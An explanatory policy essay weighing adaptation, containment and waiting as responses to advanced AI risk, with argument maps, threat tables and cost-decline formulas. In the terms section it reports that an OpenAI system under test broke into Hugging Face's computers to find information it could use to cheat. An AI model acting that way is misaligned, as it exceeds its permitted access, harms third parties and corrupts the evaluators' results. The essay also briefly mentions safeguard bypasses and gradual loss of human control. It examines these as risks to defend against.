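# Are society's defences against rapidly advancing AI adequate preparation or a token effort?

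## What the dispute is about and what would count as enough

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses risks ranging from online fraud to the loss of human control over important decisions, and people disagree about how society should prepare for them. Some want to build defences, some want to slow or restrict the technology, and some expect ordinary adjustment to be enough. The technology keeps improving, so a defence that works against this year's systems may fail against next year's.

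Many writers picture AI as an approaching wave. In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, the columnist Peggy Noonan described people on a beach who see a tsunami coming, think they cannot stop it and wonder which way to run. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview that the wave was "so close we can see it on the horizon" and complained that people were explaining it away as a trick of the light (Futurism and Fortune, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, called his book on the subject *The Coming Wave*. The interviewer in Roland Berger's *AI and society* summed up the book's warning as a "tsunami of change" that people may be unable to control.

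The tsunami image fits in that the warning comes before the harm, and people have to act before they know how large the harm will be. It misleads because companies and governments decide which AI systems exist and how widely they spread, whereas nobody can shrink a tsunami. Amodei (2026) makes this objection himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the idea that building AI is like throwing dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also reject "technological determinism", in a passage that oliviahelens quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

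*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a closer comparison, to climate change. A country can cut its emissions to limit warming. It can also adapt, for example by building flood defences, to limit the damage from whatever warming still comes. The paper cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Governments pursue both approaches to climate change, and much of the argument is about how much should go to each.

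### Three strategies

*Adaptation* means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. A hospital adapts when it installs backup power so that an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid does not kill its patients.

*Containment* means limiting which AI systems people build, who gets them or how fast they advance. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman 2024) took the word from Cold War strategy. Containment policies vary widely in strength. Anthropic adopted a mild one in November 2026. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed the main first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks,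 mostly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, proposes a far stricter policy in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. *Nonproliferation* is containment that aims to keep most actors from getting a dangerous capability, and it can leave a few companies free to go on building.

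*Riding it out* means making no special preparation and relying on markets, existing institutions and gradual adjustment. One version is to apply existing law to AI. Courts would hold the user, maker or seller of an AI system responsible for its decisions, depending on the situation, and legislators would write no separate laws for AI. The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (2023) recommended this, drawing on the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, but only as one of six ways to contain AI.

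Riding it out also appears as a forecast. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* expects cost, institutional caution and public scepticism to keep the spread of AI incremental and uneven, with a retreat to specialised tools. Events in 2026 have gone against the predicted retreat. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. How quickly businesses and public bodies adopt AI is a separate matter. Slow adoption protects jobs for a while, but it offers little protection from criminals, who can use AI without an organisation's approval.

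Most people in this dispute mix the strategies. Amodei wants slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Bernardi and colleagues write about adaptation but recommend that companies release models in stages, a form of containment, to give society time to adapt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* combines limits on capabilities that favour attackers with stronger AI for defenders and better public health planning. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience and mutual restraint between states as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The Trump administration is also hard to place. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, but later the same month the White House issued an accord that, as Amodei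 notes, recommended steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let in outside evaluators.

The dispute is about which measures should come first and whether they are enough. Krueger grants that other measures reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level". Narayanan and Kapoor hold nearly the opposite view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they want heavy investment in defences spread across society. In their earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that drastic interventions could make matters much worse. Amodei's position is between the two. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a slower pace.

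The two sides disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Krueger thinks human extinction could be more likely than not without a change of course, and a defence that usually works is a poor one against that outcome. Someone who worries mainly about fraud can accept a filter that misses one message in a hundred.

### Terms that the dispute depends on

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Roland Berger's *Are we heading for an AI-pocalypse soon?* quotes the British government's similar definition, which refers to "today's most advanced models". The standard rises as models improve. A dangerous capability does not stay at the frontier, because newer models surpass it and cheaper ones reproduce it.

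An *open-weight model* is one that lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot withdraw access later. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams with the parameters can often remove the model's safeguards cheaply, so the developer cannot rely on those either.

*Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. One example in AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* is school pupils who humiliate women and girls with fake sexual images made by freely available models. *Loss of control* is harm done by AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. In a limited case in July 2026, an OpenAI system that was taking a test broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and found secret information it could use to cheat (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs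 to slow down for safety*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Bernardi's group also uses the term for a slower process, in which institutions hand over one high-stakes decision after another until no human can oversee them.

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, once both have it. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the attackers who exploit them and the companies that repair them. It is hard to tell in advance which side will gain more, and AI Resilience attributes much of the disagreement over open release to that uncertainty.

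*Resilience* is a society's capacity to adapt, withstand harm and recover from it. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the capacity to adapt, which they describe as a repeating cycle: assess the risks, work out possible responses, then put the responses in place and measure whether they work. A society can assess a risk well but be poor at putting responses in place. They note that measures against smoking still took decades after its dangers were widely understood. Some supporters of resilience are mainly concerned with competition between countries. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a nation's long-run gain from AI is its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risks well gives a nation an advantage over its rivals.

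### From a capability to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues show where a defence can act by dividing the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages aimed at particular people.

A developer trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages (development). The model becomes available to many users, including a criminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee is deceived by one of the messages, and the criminal gets into confidential files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

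Containment acts on development and diffusion. The developer might train the model to refuse such requests, or offer it only through an online service from which it can expel abusers. Adaptation takes both steps as given and works on the rest of the chain, in three ways:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can hide its employees' names and contact details, and the state can punish offenders visibly enough to deter others.
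- *Defence* accepts that the messages will arrive and lowers the chance that they succeed. The company trains its staff and installs tools that flag suspicious mail. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a handful of people, each of whom needs a colleague's approval to open them.
- *Remedy* accepts that the thief gets in and limits what follows. The company can plant false documents among the real ones. Governments can make it less attractive for engineers to work for the foreign state, because stolen plans are often of little use without the know-how that nobody wrote down.

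AI Resilience considers a variant in which the criminal steals from individuals' accounts. Insurance or compensation can remedy this harm more simply and completely because money can be paid back, whereas remedies for the worst harms are the weakest.

The framework contains no formula, but a rough one helps to show what it implies:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

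Avoidance lowers the first factor, defence the second and remedy the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country halves all three, cutting harm to an eighth of its former level. If AI then lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, harm rises to 1.25 times the original level, even though all three measures work. Without them, it would have risen to ten times that level. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the baseline is the original harm or the harm that would have occurred without the measures. People who disagree about whether a defence is adequate or useless are sometimes just using different baselines.

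The same division applies to very different threats. The table gives some examples from Bernardi and colleagues, who offer them as illustrations and do not claim that each would work.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-made media | Criminalise interference; check that social media accounts belong to humans | Public awareness campaigns; records of where an image came from | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
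| AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure | International agreements on prosecution; early detection of intruders | AI that finds and repairs flaws; sharing of warnings | Backup systems; rehearsed repairs; compensation |
| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removal of harmful AI decision-makers; shared incident reports |

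The entries for loss of control are the least convincing. People can remove a harmful AI decision-maker only if they still have the power to do so, and the threat is that they will not. Bernardi's group also counts research on making AI systems follow human wishes as a defence, but that research changes the AI system itself, so it hardly fits the group's own definition of adaptation. For some of the gravest harms, then, adapting to a technology is hard to distinguish from changing it.

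### Four tests of adequacy

A *token measure* is a defence too small, too late or aimed at the wrong harm to change the outcome much, though it may look like preparation. Four questions separate token measures from adequate ones:

1. Does the defence address the harm in question?
2. Is it in place before the capability spreads?
3. Is it large enough?
4. Does it still work if the threat is worse than planned for?

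The arms manufacturer's anti-phishing course addresses one route into its files and does nothing about a disloyal employee or a worker whose job AI has taken. Staff also need to take the course before criminals get the model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available. A defence that takes longer than that to build leaves a period without protection. Whether a defence is large enough depends partly on how many organisations it covers. If the manufacturer trains its staff but its forty suppliers don't train theirs, a thief can send phishing emails to the suppliers instead. For a whole country, judging size means comparing current spending with the number of hospitals, water companies and town councils that need protection.

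The last question is how a defence fails. Staff who have learned to spot fraudulent messages by their clumsy grammar lose that protection all at once when a model writes flawless prose. A rule that only five people can open the sensitive files still limits the damage, however good the messages become. Yet both measures might look equally effective in a test against last year's attacks.

Containment has to pass the same tests. Lotz reports that Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and it is small. A slowdown also helps only if the extra time is put to use. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to make strong ones safe. He argues that spending an extra year or two on that work now could greatly reduce the danger.

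The four questions leave aside another version of the "token" charge. Vighi (2026), in *Preparedness*, suggests that talk of readiness for a cyber crisis may protect the economic order that created the risk. This complaint is about who benefits from a defence, so it could be true even of a defence that works well.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the four questions. The arguments for each strategy show what it assumes about speed and the type of harm. Formal models use such assumptions to estimate how much time and money defence needs, but the estimates are only as good as the inputs. The outcomes of past preparations for disasters and new technologies are known, though most of those threats developed more slowly. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single tool or training course on attackers or defenders, but they are usually small. Events up to December 2026, including leaks of restricted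 AI, a rush to repair software and shifts in employment, give the most direct evidence on timing. Evidence on harms that have not yet happened comes from exercises and expert forecasts, which rely on judgement. Counts of money, staff and laws measure how much preparation exists, though a large budget can still be spent on the wrong defence.

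## The arguments for adapting, for restricting and for waiting

People who disagree about how to handle AI misuse often agree about the danger. Like supporters of strict nonproliferation, Toner accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some groups would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. They disagree about how long anyone can keep a dangerous capability scarce, and what to do in the meantime.

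### Adapting while a capability is still scarce

Toner made her case for adaptation in 2025. In outline it runs:

- Premise 1: The first model with a given dangerous ability is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly.
- Premise 2: An attacker needs only that ability, and not the best model of the day.
- Premise 3: A government that wants to deny attackers the ability must therefore watch more people and more machines every year, with less and less success.
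- Premise 4: While the ability is still scarce, defenders know what is coming and have time to prepare.
- Conclusion: Governments should concentrate on preparing, and restrict access only to gain time for it.

Toner distinguishes two possible targets for policy. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models are at a given time. Training these models takes more computing power each year, so few organisations can do it. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the US power grid. That ability may need a world-class computing cluster when it first appears, but it can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of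 uranium.

This distinction determines which restrictions make sense. Export controls can limit how many organisations train frontier models, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Terrorists need a fixed level of capability, so Toner expects permanent restrictions to fail against them.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. Developers can hold a capability back, as they already do by keeping new models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. Researchers can also recognise the danger sooner, since a test that reveals a capability six months earlier gives defenders six more months without restricting anyone. In 2025 she thought that tests of whether AI helps novices create known pathogens had already given enough warning to start work on defences. Such defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective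 equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains of flu.

The weakest premise is that defenders have enough time, as Toner acknowledges. If several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances." A single threat could also be too much. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Or the operators of power and water systems might be unable to change their practices in time. She limits the argument to misuse and is less hopeful that adaptation would help against loss of control.

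Estimates from 2026 suggest that defenders have little time to adapt. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by about eight months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has cyber capabilities like those of the leading American models or will have them in slightly less than a year. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old equipment cannot do it in eight months, even with clear warning.

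Ee and Kraprayoon support buffers but point out that a buffer provides extra time without a plan for using it. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, turn AI models into tools that a water company can run, and send engineers to install them. They also note that a buffer delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

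A better model only finds a flaw sooner. The water company still has to test the repair and install it without cutting off the supply. Some people nevertheless think defenders can skip most of this work, because they will always have better models than the attackers. Toner accepts that better models will help in some cases.

### One barrier or many

Kapoor and Narayanan also favour adaptation. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a policy with a single chokepoint is brittle. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical chokepoint in enriched uranium, and enforcing it still took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match frontier models within months. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo such a policy. A single failure would not remove defences spread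 across many places, so Kapoor and Narayanan would use restriction only to gain a few months for building them.

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees with them that the economic evidence so far fits a normal technology. But he worries that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee, that some of these could be dangerous, and that AI that builds better AI could produce them very fast. He observes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or viruses. He concludes, in a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, that an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market.

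Thompson does not define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan propose three marks:

1. The intervention is precautionary: it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

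They treat these as matters of degree, so the more of them an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, and they call export controls on chips modest. An intervention the following month ranks much higher. After Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the White House imposed export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both that model and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos (the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026)). Officials acted on a weakness before any known attack, the burden fell on the company and its customers, and the order came from the executive branch alone.

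Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that, as dangerous models spread, a government committed to restriction might have to escalate to banning open-weight models, licensing every release and even controlling where researchers travel. They fairly challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Supporters can answer that a government that wants only to gain 30 days, not to keep the capability scarce for good, can require a 30-day review before release and go no further.

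Spreading defences protects less when each one guards a separate target than when several guard the same target. To take an invented figure, suppose any one defence fails one time in five. If a biological attack must get past three independent defences, such as DNA screening, early detection and a vaccine, it succeeds less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if a criminal can choose among 100 hospitals, each with a single defence of the same quality, about 20 are open to attack. The hospitals, schools and small public agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about are separate targets, so attackers can choose among them.

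They also concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restriction appeals to politicians partly because one executive order can start it. So a weak government may be less able to carry out resilience than restriction, even if resilience is the better strategy on paper.

Their reply also answers only part of Thompson's point about surprise. Backup power and rehearsed repairs help against attacks that nobody predicted, but a vaccine or a software patch has to fit a known threat. A government worried about unforeseen abilities would have to examine the newest and most powerful models, whatever they turn out to do. In Toner's terms that is a frontier target, so her objection to chasing a fixed capability does not apply.

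### Keeping the capability out of reach

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the case for restriction that Toner set out to rebut. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang the head of AI at Meta. Their argument about terrorism has this structure:

- Premise 1: AI could let small groups carry out attacks that once required a state.
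- Premise 2: In biology and critical infrastructure, attackers have the advantage over defenders.
- Premise 3: Nobody should spread a technology widely if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic.
- Premise 4: States and companies can keep such AI away from terrorists.
- Conclusion: They should do so, by controlling chips, protecting models from theft and release, and building safeguards into the models that the public uses.

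The claim that attackers have the advantage is much stronger for biology than for software. A pathogen multiplies while scientists are still working on a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. For infrastructure, Hendrycks and colleagues base the claim on "patch lag", the delay before operators install software fixes. It can last for years, because some plants cannot shut down for an update and some software makers have gone out of business. But they note that patch lag is not much of a problem for frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser. It is therefore partly a result of neglect, and money can reduce it. Even in biology, attackers may not have the advantage at every stage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and defenders can intervene at each of these points.

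The claim that states can keep the technology from terrorists depends on three measures. The first is *compute security*, which means knowing where the advanced chips are. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, and buyers would report every transfer. Inspectors would check data centres using tamper-evident cameras. Chips could also estimate their own position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch themselves off in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it.

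They support the focus on chips with a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. This does not answer Toner, because although more computing power produces a better model, the amount needed for one particular ability could still fall steeply enough to bring it within a terrorist's reach. A terrorist who can download a finished model also doesn't need to train one.

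Much therefore depends on *information security*, which means protecting trained parameters and research ideas. This includes vetting staff, limiting access to those who need it and watching for insiders who believe that AI should be free to all. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to stop terrorists and rogue employees. They think security that could defeat a superpower's spies is implausible, because it would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. So they accept that China may obtain dangerous models, and they propose an international ban on releasing the parameters of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They are optimistic because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on dangerous weapons out of self-preservation. The ban would have to cover every country able to build such a model, and a single open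 release would permanently defeat it.

The remaining approach is *AI security*, which covers models that people use through a company's service. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a genuine virologist can get fuller access. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass such safeguards before one succeeded. They propose presuming developers partly liable when someone uses their AI to cause serious harm, which would encourage better safeguards without specifying them in law.

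The two camps are closer than they look. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two before open release so that defenders can prepare, which she wants too. They still disagree about indefinite restriction, and there her argument about falling costs seems stronger. But her argument that restrictions will leak does not show that defences will work. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about biology and Toner is right about costs, both strategies could fail against an engineered pathogen. Because a capability cannot spread until someone builds it, that possibility is a reason to slow frontier development itself.

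### Suleyman's containment

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman argues for containing technology, though he also holds that useful technologies always spread and that their inventors soon lose control of how people use them. The more powerful a technology is, the more this matters. In *From the Page* (2025), an excerpt from the book, he defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies". According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". The reviewers find the policy proposals the most problematic part of the book. Showing that containment is necessary does not show that it is achievable, and Suleyman's own history of technology suggests that it is not.

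Suleyman narrows the gap by asking for less than the word "containment" implies. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that the aim was "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". His programme included licences for developers, audits, treaties, companies staffed with critics, and a form of adaptation, public programmes to soften job losses. He called the programme a "first critical step". This is more plausible than closing technologies down, but its success depends on many measures that the word does not describe.

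By November 2025 Suleyman was using "contain" differently. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) defines it as "secure and control" and applies it to an AI system that keeps getting smarter. The essay announced a Microsoft team that would build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance, preferably as specialised systems for fields such as medicine. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". In September 2026 he described advanced AI as a possible new species that could increasingly compete with human abilities, according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026).

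Suleyman is still concerned, but his later argument gives developers more of the work. A company that chooses to build a specialised medical system can't stop a competitor from building something more dangerous, and Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems might develop faster. He says no developer or safety researcher he has met has a reassuring answer to how such systems can be made safe. By his own account, then, containment in this sense is a research goal that society can't yet rely on.

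### Waiting and correcting

Waiting has had a powerful adherent. Until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the Trump administration was "adamantly laissez-faire" about AI, as the Stimson Center puts it, in the belief that light regulation would keep the United States ahead. A careful defence of that policy would go like this:

- Premise 1: AI changes society only as fast as organisations adopt it, and they adopt it slowly.
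- Premise 2: Rules written before the harms are clear tend to aim at the wrong ones, and they have costs of their own.
- Premise 3: Using the technology reveals the real problems, and courts, markets and regulators can then correct them.
- Conclusion: Society should make no special preparation now.

Each premise has evidence behind it. Thompson notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example of premature rules: the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it could help criminals. The government later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The evidence for correction is that coal mining and meatpacking both went through what Thompson calls an early period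 of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject waiting as a response to misuse, and want investment now in defences for hospitals and power grids. They do apply part of the argument for waiting to superintelligence. Jotwell quotes their comparison with the first Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. On this view, better preparation for superintelligence can wait until it is closer.

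Criminals do not wait for the rest of society to adopt AI, so supporters of a hands-off policy cannot rely on slow adoption to prevent misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject the policy, say its supporters believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so that even hostile users pose no real threat. Waiting would be reasonable if that were true for every kind of attack, but it is a large claim to rely on without preparing for the chance that it is wrong.

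The objection to premature rules is sound but limited. A badly drafted licensing law can do lasting damage, but a hospital's backup generator is useful even if no AI attack comes. Learning from harm also requires that early harms be survivable and mistakes reversible. Those conditions often hold for fraud and partly hold for changes in the job market, which officials can watch as they happen, but they don't hold for a pandemic or the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

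The American experience suggests another drawback of waiting. After Mythos appeared, officials dropped their hands-off policy and had to improvise. In June they banned worldwide access to the model and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest one, then lifted both restrictions by the end of the month (reported in Lawfare). A government that puts off preparation may end up imposing hurried restrictions, the outcome that supporters of waiting most want to avoid.

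### Whether modest defences do harm

Some critics think modest defences can be worse than useless, because they make people feel safe. Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's response to Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but the country's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many vulnerable old people had not taken them. When the controls ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed. In this case, the false sense of security came from a restriction. The Stimson Center makes a similar complaint about limits on AI models, which it says draw money and attention away from repairing software. It notes that the administration has also proposed cutting $700 million from the US cyber defence agency's budget for 2027, though the timing does not show that one policy caused the other.

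Supporters of adaptation reply that they never offered it as a substitute for safer AI. AI Resilience presents adaptation as a backup for when a model's safeguards fail, and Toner writes that anyone who takes her argument as a reason to relax has misread it. The critics' worry, however, is that people may not use modest defences the way these supporters intend.

The charge that modest measures create false security holds only if they displace stronger ones that would otherwise have happened, which is sometimes doubtful. Amodei wrote in 2026 that transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs were "not enough", but had "felt like all that was possible". If he was right about the politics, the alternative was no measures at all. He has an interest here, because he heads a company that stronger rules would bind, but he is not using the existing measures to reassure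 anyone when he publicly calls them inadequate.

The objection about who pays is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, though they admit that restrictions are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Without other arrangements, hospitals, schools and taxpayers will bear the costs of resilience. Ee and Kraprayoon add that security firms have little incentive to serve small, poorly funded organisations, so nobody may pay for the defences those organisations need.

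Choosing a defence does not settle who pays for it. A government could charge AI developers for protecting hospitals, or recover money after an attack under the liability rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Restriction also harms honest users, who lose access when a company withdraws a model to keep it from criminals. Small firms that are not among the company's trusted partners lose the most.

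Vighi makes the most sweeping accusation, which links preparedness to the economic order. He argues that a major cyberattack would expose an overvalued AI industry, and that if none comes, fear of one will still enrich security companies. Both outcomes would fit his account, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. His argument is also not a reason for hospitals to go without backups.

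A narrower argument concerns the standard that developers have to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that early nuclear risk analyses established how much danger society would accept, and that those limits still govern safety-critical systems. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West want one to be decided democratically. Without a limit, a developer can use almost any outside defence to justify releasing a riskier model. A fixed limit on the model itself would remove that excuse, because outside defences, such as a hospital's backup generator, would not count towards meeting it.

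## Models of how much time and money defence needs

Toner's case for adaptation depends on how long a dangerous capability stays too expensive for attackers. A short formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the first model with the capability costs C to train, the cost of matching it falls by a factor of f each year, and an attacker can spend B. After t years the cost is C/f^t. The attacker can afford to train a matching model once that cost has fallen to B, so the wait in years is

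t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an initial cost of $100 million and an attacker with $1 million, both purely illustrative figures. The cost has to fall a hundredfold. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes two years, and if it falls threefold a year, about 4.2.

Doubling the starting price, C, gives defenders only ln(2)/ln(f) more years, which is under four months if costs fall tenfold a year (f = 10). A tax that doubled the price of every training run would therefore help them much less than slowing the fall in cost from tenfold to threefold a year, which would add more than two years.

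The formula covers only attackers who train their own model. If a developer releases a model's parameters, or a thief steals them and passes them on, attackers no longer have to wait for training to become cheap, because they pay only to run the model. That is quickly getting cheaper too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Defenders therefore have only until cheap training, open release or theft, whichever comes first. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, release will often come first.

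### How fast the cost falls

Researchers often estimate f by choosing a level of performance, finding the models that reached it with the least computing power at successive dates, and measuring how fast the required computing power fell. Ho and colleagues' standard estimate from 2024, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is about threefold a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the analysis combined different performance levels. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an estimate of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, gives about 3.5.

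| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Origin of the figure | Wait if C = $100m and B = $1m | Extra wait if C doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years | 12 months |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 3.6 months |
| 20 | MIRI's forecast for the following year | 1.5 years | 2.8 months |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 years | 2.1 months |

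The range is wide because the data are poor. Developers often keep their computing budgets secret, and a few models can dominate a trend. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. As a yearly rate, that would be an absurd fall of more than 200-million-fold in the computing power needed for the same performance.

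These estimates also measure computing power, whereas C and B are in dollars. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, which would shorten the two-year wait to about 1.8 years. Small developers can save more by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early case described by Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the computing power.

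However, attackers with little money may gain less from better training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress in algorithms has mostly favoured large training runs. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. For someone with $1 million, the cost may therefore fall more slowly than the table suggests.

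The formula also treats f as constant, but AI that speeds up AI research would raise f during the wait. If f rose from 10 to 50 after the first year, the two-year wait would shrink to about 1.6 years. The estimates rely on models released before the acceleration that Amodei described in 2026, so planning around the lower values of f now looks less safe.

### Whether defenders finish in time

A hospital that needs three years to replace its old equipment would be exposed for a year at f = 10 but would finish more than a year early at f = 3. Any warning before the first dangerous model appears adds to the time available.

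Hospitals do not all work at the same speed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when developers should release open weights, gives the chance that defenders with early access finish within a window of τ years as 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is one divided by the average time they need. If hospitals need three years on average, about 75% finish within 4.2 years, 49% within two years and 20% within eight months. A window as long as the average job leaves more than a third of them unprotected. The formula probably overstates how many finish within short windows, because it gives a hospital the same chance of finishing in the first month as in any later one, even if the hospital has not yet found the money.

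Longer windows make honest users wait too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines what length of early access serves defenders best. It notes that a company also considers what it loses by delaying release, so it may choose a shorter window than society would want. Its analysis assumes all defenders are alike and covers a single release. In practice, a new AI model may appear while hospitals are still dealing with the last one.

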